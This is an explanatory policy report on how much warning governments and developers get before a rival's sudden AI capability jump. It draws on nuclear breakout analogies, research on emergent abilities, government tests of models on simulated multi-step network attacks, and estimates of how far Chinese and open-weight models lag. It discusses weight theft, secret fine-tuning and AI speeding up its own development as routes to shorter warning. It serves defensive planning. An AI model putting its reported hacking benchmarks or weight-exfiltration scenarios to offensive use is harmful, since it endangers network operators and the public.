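# Warning time before a rival's sudden AI capability jump, and how stolen weights and undisclosed fine-tuning shorten it

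## What is warning time, and when does it begin?

Warning time is the interval between when a decision-maker accepts a warning about a rival as credible and when the rival can use the capability. Defence planners have long used the idea for invasions and nuclear weapons. It also applies to artificial intelligence, because developers sometimes train a model that does useful work on a task where earlier models failed. Such a change is a capability jump if it happens within weeks or a few months and the task is consequential, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. The length of the warning time determines what a decision-maker can still do about a rival's jump.

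Different recipients would use the notice differently. An AI developer that expects a rival's model to find many software flaws can search the same software with its own model first and send fixes to the maintainers. A regulator can tell hospitals, banks and power companies what to patch. An intelligence service would try to confirm the report, after which its government might open talks or restrict chip sales. Some governments might go further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's destabilising AI project, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. These measures take very different lengths of time. A company may patch one program within days, while two governments may need months to agree on an agenda.

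### The AI terms

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and the code to run them. To train the model, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text or other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. Training a leading model occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers count the total work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The finished weights are files, and anyone who has them, the code and enough chips can run the model.

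Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually at a fraction of the original cost. A company might fine-tune a general model on legal documents, or make it better at finding software flaws through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Fine-tuning is undisclosed when the developer doing it hides its existence, its purpose or the starting model from regulators, rivals or the original developer.

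Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. Exfiltration means copying weights or other secrets out of a developer's systems without authorisation.

A rival who cannot get a model's weights may still copy some of its skill through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, such as training recipes and methods of preparing data. An employee who changes jobs can carry some of this knowledge in their head.

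### The formula

Let L be the time from the start of the rival's effort to a usable capability. Let D be the detection delay, which runs from the same start until someone accepts a credible warning. Warning time is then

W = L − D.

The warned party also needs time to act. If its response takes time R, the remaining margin is W − R, or L − D − R.

Suppose a rival needs 12 months to train a model with some dangerous skill, the warning takes 4 months to arrive and be accepted, and the response takes 6 months. Warning time is 8 months and the margin is 2 months. If the rival instead obtains a copy of somebody else's weights and needs only 2 months to put them to use, and nothing else changes, warning time falls to −2 months and the margin to −8 months. The warning then comes two months after the rival could have started using the model. The table adds two cases in which the rival hides its work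 better. All the numbers are invented, and as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier developer's weights.

| Invented case, in months | L | D | R | W | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival trains its own model | 12 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Rival copies the weights | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | −8 |
| Rival trains its own model in greater secrecy | 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Rival copies the weights in greater secrecy | 2 | 10 | 6 | −8 | −14 |

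Theft shortens L and secrecy lengthens D, and each month lost to either reduces the margin by a month. Better surveillance can reduce D only to zero, at which point warning time equals L. If L is 2 months and R is 6, a defender who learns of the theft on the day it happens is still 4 months short. Only a faster response, prepared in advance, or an obstacle that slows the rival would close that gap.

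L and D are probably not independent. A project that starts from finished weights needs fewer chips and people than one that starts from nothing, so outsiders have less to notice. A transfer that shortens L may well lengthen D relative to L.

### Two sources of warning

A government can learn what is coming without observing the rival. If the leading developer tests its own new model and finds that it can break into networks, everyone who sees the result knows roughly what followers will have later. The delay is called the lag, the number of months a follower takes to match the leader's best model. If, for example, the lag is 7 months and the leader takes 1 month to test its model and convince the authorities, 6 months of warning remain. The rival may not have started by then, in which case D is negative and warning time is longer than L.

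This kind of warning is more useful for predicting what will happen than when. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that a rival's new capability can be a strategic surprise for the United States even if the United States had it first. Its example of surprise through timing is the first Soviet atomic bomb. American officials knew that such a bomb was possible, but by the paper's count the test of August 1949 came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had predicted. The paper classes the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a similar shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

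The leader gets no warning from its own models if the rival reaches the capability first, because the leader's laboratory then contains nothing to learn from. It also gets none if it never tests its models for that capability. If the rival has copied the leader's weights, the warning is very short, because the lag is only the time it takes to copy the weights and set up the model.

The other source is what an outsider can observe of the rival's own effort, such as chip purchases, data centre construction, hiring and leaks from staff, though the project's owners would rather hide it. This source is harder to use and less reliable, but it is the only one available when the rival is ahead.

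### When the clock starts

Under the definition above, warning time begins when someone accepts the warning, which is later, often much later, than the first piece of evidence. Defence planners arrived at a similar rule. *Strategic Warning Time* (Ball, 1993), a thesis on defence planning for New Zealand, describes how NATO and Australia measured warning time. NATO counted from when it became evident that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was preparing to attack until fighting broke out. An Australian strategy paper of 1973 counted from the government's acceptance of a perceived threat. A warning has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it, and Ball emphasises acceptance because in many past surprise attacks someone on the defending side did have warning.

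NATO planners assumed that the Pact would need about four days to mount a very limited attack with its standing forces, nine days to prepare a more ambitious one and two weeks for a campaign against all of Western Europe. American reinforcements needed ten days to arrive and perhaps another five to become ready. By the formula, reinforcements that took the full fifteen days would leave a margin of −1 day, even if NATO accepted the warning on the first day of a two-week mobilisation. The United States tried to reduce R by storing equipment in Europe in advance, planning for airlift and, during the 1980s, keeping nearly six divisions' worth of troops there.

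Intelligence services usually divide warning into strategic and tactical, but they have never agreed on the line between them. A 2017 US Defense Department handbook, reproduced in Proctor's *The Warning Renaissance* (2024), places strategic warning months to years before the threat materialises, operational warning days to weeks before, and tactical warning typically hours before or less. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the most comprehensive American handbook on the subject, instead defined strategic warning as a judgement that the enemy had probably decided to use force, whether or not the attack was close. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes a competing view, influential in the United States for years, that warning means judging that an attack is imminent. On that view, the firmest warnings come in the last days or hours.

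That last kind of warning is nearly useless for a measure that takes months. Evidence that a rival is assembling what it needs for a dangerous model would count as strategic warning, and evidence that the finished model is already probing networks would be tactical. Proctor would drop both terms. He argues that fixed time frames let agencies deny responsibility for threats that fall outside them, and that what counts as timely depends on how fast the threat develops and which decisions the recipient faces. That seems right for AI, where R varies so much across measures.

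Warnings seldom arrive all at once. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), a formerly classified US estimate, treats warning as a continuous process that is ambiguous at first and then becomes a flow of reassessments. It predicts that intelligence agencies would agree on the Warsaw Pact's capabilities and readiness throughout a crisis, but perhaps only late on whether the Pact meant to attack. It also concedes that intelligence officers could not predict when policymakers would consider themselves adequately warned. Australia's defence minister Kim Beazley went further in the 1980s, denying in a remark quoted by Ball that warning "starts on a given day".

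So the formula works for one decision at a time. A developer can start checking its own systems based on a rumour, but a regulator needs much better evidence to order an expensive shutdown. Suppose the rival's project takes 12 months, and the same evidence, as it accumulates, is enough for the developer to act after 2 months and the regulator after 8. The developer then has 10 months of warning and the regulator has 4.

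### Breakout time

The closest precedent for L is nuclear breakout time. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) defines this as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. For uranium, analysts often take that amount to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched material. JINSA (2022), a Washington advocacy institute, lists four factors that determine breakout time: the size of the country's stockpile of enriched uranium, how far that uranium is already enriched, the number of centrifuges, and their efficiency. The stockpile matters a great deal because reaching 20 percent enrichment takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country that already holds such material has little enrichment left to do.

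Before the interim agreement of 2013, Iran's breakout time was roughly two to three months. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (FPRI, 2015) quotes the US Secretary of State's pledge to lengthen it from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year". By the Obama administration's estimate, the 2015 agreement did this by capping the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent and limiting the centrifuges in use. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, after the United States left the deal. By June 2020 estimates ranged from three to six months. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", according to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The state of the programme is unclear after the American and Israeli air strikes of 2025 and 2026.

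JINSA argues that if breakout time is below two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a sprint and respond effectively. In other words, D and R together could exceed L, leaving no margin. The 2015 agreement's caps lengthened L, and its extra inspections were meant to keep D short.

Even here the measure had gaps. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had judged covert ones more likely. Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent; the Arms Control Association stresses that Iran's fell sharply in 2019 and 2020 without any sign of a decision to build a bomb. It also leaves out the steps needed to turn fissile material into a weapon. When the negotiations concluded, US intelligence thought those steps would take Iran about a year, partly in parallel with enrichment. Reuters reported in May 2026, in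 *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability*, that American assessments still put the time to build a weapon at up to a year. A government that missed the enrichment would therefore probably have had some time left before Iran had a weapon.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can be copied. Iran had to enrich its own material kilogram by kilogram, and a second bomb would have required a second batch. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole result of the original training at once, the owner's files stay in place, and further copies cost almost nothing. Stolen weights also have no obvious counterpart to the year of weapon-building. Some uses of a stolen model would need fine-tuning or new software around it, but others could begin as soon as the model runs.

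An AI project also doesn't have to accumulate any single material. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI chips as the equivalent of uranium, and the comparison partly holds, because chips are physical and governments can track shipments and keep inventories. But chips can be reused and have many harmless uses. A government that counts a rival's chips can estimate how much the rival could train, but learns little about what it has trained or copied. Hendrycks and colleagues treat protecting weights separately, as a matter of information security.

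No agreement can take away what a rival's engineers have learned, whether that is how to run a centrifuge or a recipe for training an AI model. US officials told the Congressional Research Service that even if Iran had gone back to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would have stayed below a year, because its engineers had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges.

The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that Iran's stockpile includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 percent. Even before a sprint begins, an analyst can use that figure to calculate breakout time in weeks. A rival's progress towards a new AI capability has no comparable measure, so estimates of L have to come from the record of how quickly earlier capabilities appeared and how quickly others reproduced them.

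## How suddenly do new AI capabilities appear?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI capabilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On such tasks, models did little better than random guessing until they reached some critical scale, and then did much better. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the change. If dangerous capabilities appear this way, a developer could test every model it has and still not know what its next model, or a rival's, will be able to do.

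### The dispute over emergent abilities

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If only a perfect answer earns a point and errors are independent, the expected score is about p^L. For a five-token answer, p = 0.5 gives a score of 3% and p = 0.9 gives 59%. A model can therefore improve steadily at single tokens while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

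They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, but their correct answers were too rare for a short test to detect. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had listed in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

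Critics accepted much of this but not the conclusion. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) added in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that people often care about all-or-nothing scores. That seems right for security, since an attacker who has most of a password still can't log in. Snell and colleagues also found that the sudden rise remained on two standard question-answering benchmarks even when they scored the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

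Later work suggests that sudden jumps are partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers longer than any in the training data. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result flipped from failure to success at a particular size. The split remained under a continuous score, so strict scoring can't fully explain it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar pattern across ten copies of each model size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. Larger ones learned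 it earlier on average, but at random points in training.

Developers of leading models can't afford to train dozens of copies. If one company's model lacks a skill, a rival's model of the same size might still have it. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, though, and the larger ones learned the tasks reliably. Luck probably matters most for skills that a model is barely able to learn.

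### A 32-step attack

Breaking into a company's network is like the arithmetic problem, because the attacker has to get many things right in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each succeeds independently with the same probability, and the first failure ends the attempt.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
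| 0.97 | 38% | 20.1 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

If the steps of a 32-step task succeed independently, raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.97 makes a model eleven times as likely to finish, although its average attempt gets only a little more than twice as far.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated 32-step attack that runs from first exploring a network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

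In the simple model, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. So halving the error rate per step may have been enough to take Mythos Preview from never finishing to finishing three times in ten.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is a simplification. At those success rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about a fifth of its attempts and Mythos Preview nearly half. Both finished fewer, although ten attempts is a small sample. Some steps may be much harder than others, so most attempts get stuck in the same place. The calculation also doesn't account for real attackers' ability to retry a failed step.

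Anyone tracking only completed attacks would have seen none, then a sudden jump. The average number of steps completed was some warning, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. A developer can measure this on its own models, but usually not on a rival's unreleased models.

A jump may not even coincide with a new product. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Chance could explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, but an observer who counted only product launches would have missed any improvement.

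Some gains need no further training. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit. A rival with the same weights and a larger token budget might finish more often. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models also became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

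These results are weaker evidence about well-defended networks. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but can't say whether it would succeed against better-defended ones.

### Steady averages and sudden tasks

Overall measures of AI progress look much smoother. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that this score has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. At the slope they use, ten times as much compute adds about 15 points. New releases often add very little, as with Claude Opus 4.8,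 which scores one point more than Opus 4.7. It scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

In one test, AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of these puzzles. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Both can be true because scores on individual tests can jump at different times while their average climbs steadily. The index helps to predict roughly how capable the next generation of models will be overall, but not when a particular capability will appear.

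### Predicting a capability before it appears

Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning of a new capability. They took models that scored no better than chance on a benchmark and fine-tuned them on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a lower level of general ability than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowered the threshold further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated back to almost no data to estimate when ordinary models would acquire the skill. Their estimates were close on four benchmarks, and in some cases they held for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

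Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ten months, which would be the warning time. Training methods also improve, perhaps threefold a year, and this would cut the warning to about six months. Both figures are optimistic, because the experiment used benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded. A developer looking for an unknown capability would first have to think of it, and then collect enough examples to train on. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning can produce a capability earlier, which a rival could exploit as easily as a forecaster.

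Other researchers look for signs of a capability before ordinary tests detect it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that measures very small probabilities of success, so it can show a trend across small models even where an ordinary test would score them zero. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tracked the internals of 30 small language models during training. One internal component formed before the models learned to continue repeated patterns, and its timing predicted when each model would learn this. The median warning was 15% of the training run, which would be about two weeks for a model that takes three months to train. The paper is a single-author preprint on small models, and researchers already knew the precursor of the skill it studied. Outsiders couldn't use the method on a rival because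 it requires access to the training run.

Forecasts that extend a trend have recently underestimated progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about three and the second by about six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, of which there were only six.

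The same happened with software. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could complete half-hour programming tasks 80% of the time, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach tasks that take an eight-hour working day in 28 months. In May, AISI calculated that the length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which would shorten the wait to 17 months. A regulator who had planned on the slower rate would have nearly a year less to prepare than expected.

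Hacking and programming may be unrepresentative, because a computer can check the answers in both, and AI developers have made their fastest progress on tasks with checkable answers. But several of the capabilities that worry governments most involve such tasks.

### Will automated research make jumps larger?

AI developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If this speeds up research enough, a developer might make several generations of progress in a few months, and its rivals would see one large jump.

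AI developers' figures show that their own use of AI has grown very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from chatbots that supplied short snippets of code to agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that account, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra.

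None of this directly measures progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and spending on agents is an input. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions.

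Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They estimate that raising Epoch's index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which lets a developer reach the old level of capability with correspondingly less compute. They also estimate that efficiency grows roughly in proportion to research effort. So if a model that scores one point higher makes research 15% more productive, that gain is eventually enough to produce the next point. If it adds less than 15%, each improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration dies out.

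The best available figure for the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, this is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. The authors think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to be rising. They describe their calibration as very rough.

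However, capabilities can jump without self-sustaining feedback. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part becomes the bottleneck. For instance, software that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. A spurt would end by itself, but a few months of it could carry a model past the threshold for some dangerous task. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely where computers can check the results, such as in software and mathematics.

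It may also be hard to tell at first whether the feedback has become strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that a developer's research could enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration becomes visible, and that rapid progress can also occur outside that regime. In a 2026 research note for METR, where they both work, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list bottlenecks, such as data and experiments, that might stop an acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

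Forecasters disagree about how likely AI progress is to speed up sharply, partly because they were asked about different things. In August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that progress, measured by the combined growth of compute and efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. A group of skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress does accelerate, even developers with similar technical skill could end up with models of very different capability.

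## How many months behind the leader are its rivals?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls such a gap "preparation time" for cyber defenders.

Some estimates compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. These comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

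### How researchers measure the lag

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on its capabilities index and counts the time since an American model first beat it. Scores within one point count as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops.

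Epoch AI found a shorter average lag, four months, between open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and generously counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the lag rose to six months.

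The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from many models' results, including results on unpublished tests. A model has an even chance of success at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then compares the Chinese model's ability with that of earlier American models. AISI's comparison covers only hacking and uses 70 short tasks and simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps.

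The table shows these methods' results for two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026). Some of the GLM-5.2 results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Chinese model | Tests | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (February and March 2026) | about 2 |
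| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, 32-step attack | below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
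| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 32-step attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On a set of maths competition problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's 78%. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Such optimisation would make the lag look shorter than it is. AISI's results may slightly overstate the lag, because its staff did not tune their set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models.

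Companies also improve their models in discrete releases, so two models rarely have the same score. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. The lag is eight months counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to the data and compare those.

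It's even less clear what counts as a match when a model succeeds only occasionally. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but its results imply several. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI first saw Mythos Preview finish it. It averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. In a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, so Kimi K3 had not yet caught up on that skill.

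AISI measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the 2026 models, so the gap clearly narrowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened again, but Epoch and AISI use different tests.

### Why a 3% gap can be half a year

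In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, reported that top Chinese models were only 3% behind their American rivals, down from about 9% in May. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks, as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. This gap in test scores doesn't measure the lag in months, so V4.1 Flash could still be half a year behind.

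To turn a score gap into time, an analyst has to divide it by the speed at which the leader's score has been rising. In October 2025 Epoch AI measured a gap of about 7 index points between open-weight and closed models. If the leader gains 15 points a year, the lag is

7 ÷ 15 × 12 = 5.6 months.

Epoch AI has since estimated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards, which would make a 7-point gap equal to 6 months. Before April 2024, according to Epoch AI, it rose only about half as fast, so the same gap would have been nearly 11 months.

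The conversion is rough because it assumes a steady rate and ignores when individual models were released. Epoch's direct count for the same 7-point gap averaged only three months, though it may have counted near misses as matches, as Epoch's 2026 rule did.

Converting the 3% into months requires knowing how fast the best LiveBench score was rising. If it rose by half a point a month, the 2.3-point gap would be nearly five months of progress, but at two points a month it would be about five weeks. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test, because no model can score more than 100. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so one could equally report that DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points.

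The percentage gap varies widely between benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the leading American model scored 65 on an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model scored 47, or 28% lower.

### What the lag is worth as a warning

If the leader's new model can do something dangerous, adding the usual lag to the date of that discovery doesn't reliably predict when a rival's model will be able to do it too. Researchers measure the lag by looking backwards, from what the follower can do now to when the leader could first do it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) includes one count based on the Artificial Analysis index, in which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had by then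 reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open-weight model will take to gain the other nine points.

AISI makes the same reservation about hacking, saying that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Followers may need longer than usual if a jump depends on a new method, but they may also need less time because they now know it can be done.

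An average over many tasks is also a poor guide to any single task. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world on one web development test, behind an Anthropic model. A follower can also be dangerous without matching the leader. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

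Because attempts are cheap, an attacker can partly make up for a model's unreliability by trying repeatedly. AISI estimates that one attempt at the 32-step attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If Kimi K3's true success rate is the one in ten seen in testing, and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts only work if the defenders don't notice the failures.

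Using the lag as a warning also assumes that the follower stays behind. On Epoch's index, every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American, but the comparison covers only models that outsiders can test.

### Internal models on both sides

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each stay internal for months before release. It also describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Outsiders can sometimes see part of this delay. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. By December 2025, eight months after o3's release and a year after its announcement, no Chinese model had beaten it on Epoch's index.

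Suppose the leader keeps a model internal for a months, the follower keeps its matching model internal for b months, and the two releases are M months apart. The follower then acquired the capability

M + a − b

months after the leader did. If M is 7, a is 4 and b is 1, the true lag is 10 months. If a is 1 and b is 4, it is only 4 months.

Someone who learns of the capability only when the leader releases it has M − b months before the follower can use it. If M is 7, that is 6 months if the follower hides its model for one month and 3 if it hides it for four. The a months before the leader's release give extra warning only to the people the leader tells. AI Frontiers suggests giving security firms the new model during this period.

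Little is known publicly about b. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good models that they keep private. His guess is reasonable, but it doesn't help to estimate b.

Policy can also change the measured lag. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic cut off everyone's access to them. According to Axios, American developers may now be warier of showing their best work. If they hold models back for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if Chinese developers make no extra progress.

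### Official estimates and the nine-month claim

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks. Axios quotes the alliance as saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months", referring to how soon AI could cripple governments and businesses. Axios connects the urgency to the rise of Chinese and Japanese models, but the quoted timeline does not measure how far behind those models are.

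*Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an estimate by Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, that open models may be only five to seven months behind. It also reports a warning that they could soon have hacking capabilities similar to those of Mythos. Five to seven months after AISI's April test of Mythos Preview would be September to November 2026. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as putting the American lead over China at six to nine months. Its own figure, across dozens of tests, is six and a half months.

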